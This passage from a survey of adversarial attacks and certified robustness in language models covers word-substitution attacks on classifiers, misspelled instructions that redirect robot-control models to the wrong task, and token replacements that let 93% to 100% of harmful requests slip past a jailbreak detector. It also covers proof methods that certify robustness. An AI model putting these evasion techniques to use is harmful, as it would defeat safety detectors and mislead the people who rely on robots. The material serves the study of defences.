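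PivotAttack caps the share of changed words at 10% plus the number of unused queries divided by the length of the text, up to a maximum that the paper's list of settings doesn't include. With 20 queries left on an 18-word review, the added allowance is over 100%, so only that maximum limits how many words the attack can change.

Liang and colleagues did not test PivotAttack with minimum similarities of 0.9 and 0.98. Its altered Yelp reviews had an average similarity of 0.995 to the originals, but that score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and changing one word in 133 would hardly lower it. More importantly, PivotAttack draws replacements from the 50 nearest words, however far away they are, and the minimum for single words stopped TextFooler more often than any other limit. PivotAttack also targets words that carry the meaning. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picks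 "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues write that modifying these words destroys the positive sentiment. If a replacement does that, the model should change its answer.

The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then tries to improve the text's quality. It repeatedly proposes a new synonym at one of the changed positions, and is more likely to accept proposals that score well on quality or that affect positions where earlier changes flipped the label. It also restores original words wherever the label stays changed. The quality score weights changing fewer words at 0.50, similarity at 0.25, grammar at 0.15 and fluency at 0.10. These are preferences, as in the penalty method GBDA, so a text that changes the label counts as a success however much it differs from the original.

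Against BERT, the middle of three query budgets gave these results:

| Dataset | Queries | Success | Words changed | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% | 0.87 |
| AG (news items) | 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 0.85 |
| Yelp | 400 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 700 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 0.98 |

With only 50 queries per MR review, LBA fooled Llama 2 on 89.6% of the reviews and a version of GPT-4o mini on 71.7%, but it had to change 19.8% of the words for GPT-4o mini.

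Guo and colleagues did not apply the 0.9 and 0.98 minimums either. The average similarities on MR and AG are so low that most of those texts would probably fail those minimums, even allowing for the different encoder. In one restaurant review that the paper presents as a good example, "top notch" service became "top buttocks" service. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts each from IMDB and MR, and their labels matched the originals 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on MR. If the 70.4% rate holds for all successful attacks on MR, only about 66% of attacks on that dataset fooled BERT while leaving the original label correct. This estimate is a little low, because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

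LBA's 93.6% success rate and PivotAttack's 47.5%, both at 100 queries against BERT on MR, are not directly comparable. Both papers also tested an older attack, TextHoaxer, on the same dataset with the same number of queries. It succeeded 37.0% of the time while changing 4.9% of the words in the PivotAttack paper, and 93.6% of the time while changing 16.9% in the LBA paper. The two BERT models and samples of reviews may differ somewhat, but the limit on changed words is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

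Limiting the number of queries to the model also lowers success rates. In LBA's tests, TextFooler fooled BERT on 13.7% of MR reviews with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. For attacks like LBA, which start from a heavily altered text, extra queries mostly improve the quality of the final text. Tripling the queries on MR raised LBA's success rate by only four percentage points but cut the share of changed words from 14.0% to 12.1%.

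### Misspelled instructions for robots

Attacks can still succeed often under strict limits. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* allows at most 12 character edits to a robot's written instruction, for every model and task. A program merges Unicode variants of the same character before computing the edit distance. Extra spaces and changes of capitalisation count as edits.

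A cap of twelve edits is loose for a 25-character command like "put the bowl on the stove". Replacing "stove" with "plate" takes only four, so the cap alone would let the attacker ask for a different task. The other checks prevent this. The altered instruction may not contain words for the attacker's goal, or phrases such as "ignore" and "instead". After spelling correction, it must have the same verb, object, relation and destination as the original. The original must also be the closest match among the robot's known commands, and a language model must classify the task as unchanged. "Put the bowl on the staove" passes every check.

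An attack counts as successful only if the bowl ends up on the plate and not on the stove. Across nine robot-control models in simulation, success rates ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%, counting only cases where the robot could carry out both tasks when asked plainly. The average number of edits per success was between 2.4 and 5.4, depending on the model. (The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole numbers can't be 2.4, and its appendix describes the underlying figures as means.)

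Halving the cap to six edits would not have stopped most of these attacks. Successful attacks on π0.5, the model with the highest attack success rate, used 2.6 edits on average. Each needed at least one edit, so at most 27% of them can have used seven or more, and a cap of six would have left the success rate at about 71% or higher. When the researchers varied how many tokens the search could modify, tighter limits mainly increased the number of queries it needed. The attacker in this study could try out instructions on the same robot in the same scene, which is a generous assumption.

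The study did not use the 0.9 and 0.98 minimums, which would be hard to apply because a list of word vectors probably has no entry for "staove". The checks preserve the meaning of the command, but a reader would spot the typo at once.

Automated checks on an attacker's changes also suggest defences. Correcting the spelling before the instruction reached π0.5 lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8% in one group of tasks. Replacing the instruction with the nearest known command lowered it to 7.4%, while the robot kept 94.2% of its normal performance. The drop to 7.4% was almost guaranteed, because the attack was only allowed to use altered instructions whose nearest known command was the original.

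### Training on unrealistic attacks

Developers often try to protect a model by adding altered texts to its training data. Loose limits make such texts easy to produce in bulk, so it would be useful if training on them also protected against more careful attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's output made models harder to fool.

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler and a version with tighter limits on the 9,595 training sentences of MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered sentences, and the tighter version produced 825. They then trained BERT on the original data plus each set, repeating the training with five random starting points. TextFooler's sentences lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while the stricter set raised it slightly. TextFooler's sentences probably lowered accuracy because some no longer fit their labels, which would teach the model mistakes such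 as treating "just memorable" as negative.

They then reran both attacks on the retrained models, using 1,000 test reviews. Neither training on the unrealistic examples nor training on the realistic ones made a significant difference to either attack.

The conflict with Jin and colleagues may be due to chance. Robustness varied a lot between starting points, and even between successive passes through the training data, so someone who trained a single model could easily have seen an improvement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from that of their number, since TextFooler supplied nine times as many. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler sentences would have made the comparison fairer.

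## Proving that no change within the limit succeeds

When an attack fails, the defender learns little, because a better search might have succeeded. A *certificate* rules that out. It is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input in the perturbation set. If N(x) is the set for an original x, and f is the model, the proof establishes that

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in N(x)$$

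A model's output can be wrong even when a proof shows that no allowed change would alter it. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. Most methods sometimes fail to find a proof even though no allowed change would alter the output, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound.

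As Maloyan notes, a formal definition of robustness requires a definition of the allowed changes. The rules of a published attack can be too loose for a proof. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted to certify models against the word swaps of GeneticAttack. But GeneticAttack checks each new swap against the already altered text, so one swap can allow or block others, and a word can drift from the original over several swaps. They instead fixed each word's replacements in advance, based on the original text, and let each word change only once.

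The defender sees only the text that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the proof therefore has to cover the changes that would turn the received text back into the original. If the attacker can insert tokens, the defender must show that *deleting* tokens from the received text would not change the output.

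### Checking every text

The simplest proof is to run the model on every text in the perturbation set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this for typos that replace a character with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. The largest set for a film-review sentence had 206 texts with at most one typo, 21,116 with at most two and 1,436,026 with at most three. News items are longer, and the researchers could not go beyond two typos for them because three would have meant about 62 million texts for the longest item.

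If the attacker can insert, delete or replace characters, and can use any character, checking every possible change is slow even when the limit is one edit. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) had to test up to 85,686 texts per news item, which took 15 to 29 seconds on average with a very small network. Longer news articles took 16 to 20 minutes each.

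Exhaustive checks can also show how much an attack misses. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a film-review classifier on attacked sentences. With up to three typos allowed, it kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, but only 25.8% when they checked every text within that limit. Newer attacks miss less. With one edit allowed, the character-level attack Charmer came within 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive result in all twelve of Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher's tests.

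### Pushing a box through the network

*Interval bound propagation* avoids listing the texts. For each word, it takes the vectors of the word and its permitted replacements, and finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box. The method then works out, layer by layer, what range of values each neuron can have. For a layer with weights W and bias b, whose inputs lie between l and u, the range runs from

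$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b \qquad\text{to}\qquad W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b$$

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones.

Suppose an adversary may change the one-word review "fine" to "good" or "nice". Each word has a vector (x₁, x₂), and the network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). It classifies the review as positive if the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero.

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
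|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| good | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| nice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Range | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 5.5 |

All three words get a positive score, so no replacement changes the answer. But the range extends below zero, so the method cannot certify the review. The lower end, −0.5, comes from combining h₁ = 1, which only "fine" produces, with h₂ = 2, which only "good" produces. The method allows this combination because it tracks each neuron separately and doesn't record which values occur together. The box also contains the point (3, 2), which isn't the vector of any word but raises the top of the range for h₁ to 3.

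Such overestimates grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow, by penalising the worst loss possible within them. They tested this on film reviews with a median of 10³¹ permitted versions each. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 0.1% and an accuracy under attack of 7.9%. After the new training, the figures were 74.2% and 75.0%, so the true accuracy under the worst permitted changes must lie between them. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

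A cruder defence would give all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them could not change the model's output. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A box lets every word change at once, so it is far too large when the limit is, say, three typos. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used a tighter shape. They placed each corner by taking a text with a single typo and tripling its distance from the original in the same direction. A text with three typos is the average of three such corners, so the shape contains it. A network trained with this shape got 73.1% of the film-review sentences right in the exhaustive check with three typos, compared with 25.8% for the network trained on attacks. On unaltered sentences it scored 74.2%, about five points lower than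 the attack-trained network.

This approach does not extend well to edit distance. If any character can replace any other at any position, the box contains every text of the same length. Insertions and deletions change the length, which the box holds fixed. The approach also has trouble with deep networks, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grew exponentially with depth and were too loose to use on BERT.

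### Voting over shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness within an edit-distance limit using only the model's outputs. A program makes many copies of the input and deletes each symbol from each copy with probability p. The model classifies all the copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the model on its own.

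Let μ be the probability that a random copy gets the winning label, and suppose that the attacker substitutes one symbol. Now delete the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability p the altered symbol is among those deleted, and the two copies are identical. The votes can differ only in the other cases, so the winning label loses at most 1 − p. If the attacker substitutes r symbols, all of them disappear with probability pʳ, and the label's new share μ′ satisfies

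$$\mu'\ \ge\ \mu-1+p^{\,r}$$

An inserted symbol is also deleted with probability p, leaving a copy of the original with random deletions. The label's probability is therefore at least pμ, which is never less than μ − 1 + p. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, the probability is at least μ − 1 + p^r. The label remains the most probable if this bound is above one half. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bound is 0.54 for five edits and 0.48 for six, so the certified radius is five.

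In practice the program estimates μ from a thousand or more copies and uses a value below the estimate to be cautious. The certificate is therefore correct with high probability but not with certainty.

They tested the method on a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a file. The last column below is the largest radius that the bound permits, which requires a unanimous vote:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
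|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | | |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The votes on a typical file were almost unanimous, so the radius depended on the deletion rate and hardly at all on the model. The certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. A 10-kilobyte file has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ versions within that distance.

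It's remarkable that a detector can recognise malware from one byte in 200. Sentences are less forgiving, since deleting 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves two words on average. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies randomised deletion to text with more than two possible labels, and Zargarbashi and colleagues measured its certified accuracy against inserted tokens:

| Inserted tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
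| Full certificate | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
| Cheap substitute | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Certificates based on random copies often need about 2,000 runs of the model per input. A substitute approves an input if the model is confident enough on a single random copy. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a few hundred sample inputs to set the confidence threshold so that wrong approvals, where an attack has changed the input's label, make up on average at most 5% of all inputs, rather than 5% of approved inputs. With five insertions, the substitute approved only 4.5% of inputs, so every approval could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

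Because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length. This increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, an increase of that size corresponds to only about five more edits.

### Limiting what one edit can do

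A *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher compute one for edit distance. Let g be the model's score for its chosen label minus its score for another label. If one edit changes g by at most G, the other label cannot overtake within

$$k=\lfloor g/G\rfloor$$

edits, apart from a possible tie when g is an exact multiple of G. The certified radius is the smallest k over all the other labels.

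G is the product of the limits for each layer. Replacing a character changes its vector by at most the greatest distance between two character vectors, and inserting or deleting one changes the sequence by at most the length of the longest vector. Suppose the larger of these numbers is 2. In a convolutional layer with a window of two characters, each vector affects two outputs. If the layer scales the change by at most 0.3 in one output and 0.2 in the other, the total change is at most (0.3 + 0.2) × 2 = 1. If the last layer doesn't enlarge it, G is 1, and a text with g = 2.5 keeps its label after any two edits.

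This proof is certain and takes a single run of the model, typically a few thousandths of a second. To make it useful, they trained networks with one convolutional layer and rescaled the layers so that G could not exceed 1. They tried three ways of measuring vectors, and the table shows the one that certified most texts at two edits:

| Dataset | Unaltered | One edit: exhaustive check | One edit: certified | Two edits: under Charmer | Two edits: certified |
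|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The method proves much less than is true, except on Fake-News, where only 50 articles were tested. The special training also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, networks trained in the ordinary way reached 86% to 89% accuracy on validation texts, with nothing certified. The rescaled networks reached 63% to 67%, while always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%.

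### Larger language models

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher see three main obstacles to using their method on current language models. First, transformers, the networks behind most of these models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Second, transformers usually take tokens as input, and changing one character can change how the text is split into tokens. Third, transformers that take single characters as input perform poorly at tasks such as classifying film reviews. Randomised deletion needs no Lipschitz constant and can delete whole tokens, but it requires many runs of the model and a fixed set of labels for the runs to vote on.

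Generated text has no such set. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why certificates for classifiers don't carry over. It concerns tampering with training data rather than prompts. A change to one token shifts the probabilities of all later ones. Requiring identical output would also count a harmless rewording as a failure, when the concern might be whether a dose changes from 2.2 to 2.3 grams. Its method instead certifies that a model will not produce particular harmful outputs.

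Some recent work uses "certified" in a weaker sense. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested 100 random variants of each medical text, with one or two edits, and called a result certified if a statistical lower bound on its stability was high enough. If all 100 variants give the same answer, one can conclude with 97.5% confidence that at least 96% of such variants would. Up to 4% could still give a different answer, and an attacker needs to find only one that does. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also certifies stability under random changes, such as stray invisible characters, but its title makes the restriction clear.

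### Certified texts with the wrong meaning

A certificate covers its whole perturbation set, including texts whose correct answer is different. Huang, Marchant and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A classifier certified on "He likes cat" against any one-word change must give both of those sentences the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one. Similarly, a certificate for one character edit on "The bridge is not safe" would also cover "The bridge is now safe", whose correct answer is the opposite. A model that gives every text the same answer has perfect certificates. A larger certified radius can therefore be a defect for short texts. This problem matters much less for malware, because few people mind if the detector also flags broken copies of a malicious program.

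Restricting the set to synonyms mostly avoids this problem but leaves out other harmless changes. Jia and colleagues' certificates cover 10³¹ versions of a typical review, but none contains an inserted word or a misspelling outside the replacement lists.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two finite lists of edits for each text. The first contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typos, and the second contains edits that change it, such as negations and altered quantities. A good text encoder's vector for the text should change very little under any edit on the first list and a lot under every edit on the second. Checking this takes simple arithmetic, but the result depends on which edits the person compiling the lists chose.

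### Balls around word vectors

Some certificates cover a ball around the word vectors instead of a set of texts. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a small classifier of toxic comments that reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state:

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t$$

Here u_t is the vector of word t, and the attacker may shift each of its coordinates by up to δ. Let a be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and b the same for B. The uncertainty r_t in the state then satisfies

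$$r_t\ \le\ a\,r_{t-1}+b\,\delta$$

If a is below 1, earlier errors fade and the uncertainty never exceeds bδ/(1 − a), but if a is above 1, the bound grows with every word. Thapliyal compared a model with a = 0.999 and one with a = 1.091. After 64 words, their bounds are about 62bδ and 2,900bδ. At δ = 0.0001, Thapliyal could certify 59% of correctly classified comments for the first model and 41% for the second. At δ = 0.001, these fell to 26% and 0.3%.

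Thapliyal calls the resulting ranges exact because the model is linear, but they can be too wide, for the same reason as in the "fine" example. If two coordinates of the state store the same input and the score is their difference, the score never changes, yet calculating with a separate range for each coordinate allows it to change. The exact range would be easy to calculate, because a linear model's score is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. The score can therefore change by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

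It is much harder to tell which texts lie inside the ball. Thapliyal measured the distances between word vectors and found that δ = 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. At 0.001, the ball includes only swaps between the closest synonyms. The 59% therefore applies to a set that contains few texts besides the original, perhaps none. Insertions fall even further outside the ball, because they shift every later word. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues note that certificates of this kind typically cover no edit-distance limit, however small.

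Thapliyal also built a larger detector for jailbreak prompts, but the proof does not apply to it. An attack that made small shifts to the word vectors lowered the detector's average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt escaped detection. When attackers instead replaced whole tokens in 30 plainly worded harmful requests, 93% of the requests escaped if the attacker saw only the scores, and all of them escaped if the attacker could use gradients. The detector's resistance to small vector shifts thus poorly predicted its resistance to changes in the text.

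### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

For programs that act on sensor readings, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute the limit instead of choosing it in advance. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, they take a finished policy and the lowest acceptable average reward, then find the largest error in the sensor's probabilities that keeps the reward above that level. They call this the *Policy Observation Robustness Problem*.

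Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors using a reading that is correct 90% of the time. It earns 10 points for the right corridor and loses 10 for the wrong one, so it averages 8. If an attacker can lower the probability of a correct reading by δ, the average falls to 8 − 20δ. Someone who requires an average of at least 5 can find the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. A δ of 0.2 gives 4, which is too low, and 0.1 gives 6, which is enough. The midpoint, 0.15, gives exactly 5, so it is the largest tolerable δ.

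Real problems have no such simple formula, but halving still works because a larger δ can never raise the worst-case reward. The algorithm has to compute that worst case for each δ it tries.

Kraske and colleagues consider two kinds of error. A *sticky* error depends on the true state and the program's action, and follows the same rule throughout the run. A *non-sticky* error can also depend on everything that has happened so far. The non-sticky attacker is at least as strong, but its worst case can be computed in polynomial time, while the algorithm for sticky errors may need exponential time. Rahmani and colleagues' fixed replacements and McMahan and colleagues' step-by-step choices differed in the same way. If the policy has a finite memory, a non-sticky attacker needs to know only the current contents of that memory, not the whole history.

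The algorithms handled problems with tens of thousands of states. Their formal guarantee assumes exact reward calculations, but the tested versions use close approximations.

Kraske and colleagues are mainly concerned with worn or badly calibrated sensors, but a worst-case calculation also covers deliberate tampering of the same size, where size is measured as a probability. In the corridor example, a δ of 0.15 allows completely wrong readings as long as they are rare. That limit does not cover the perfect illusory attack in Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example, which raises the probability of a wrong reading in state 1 from 0 to 1.
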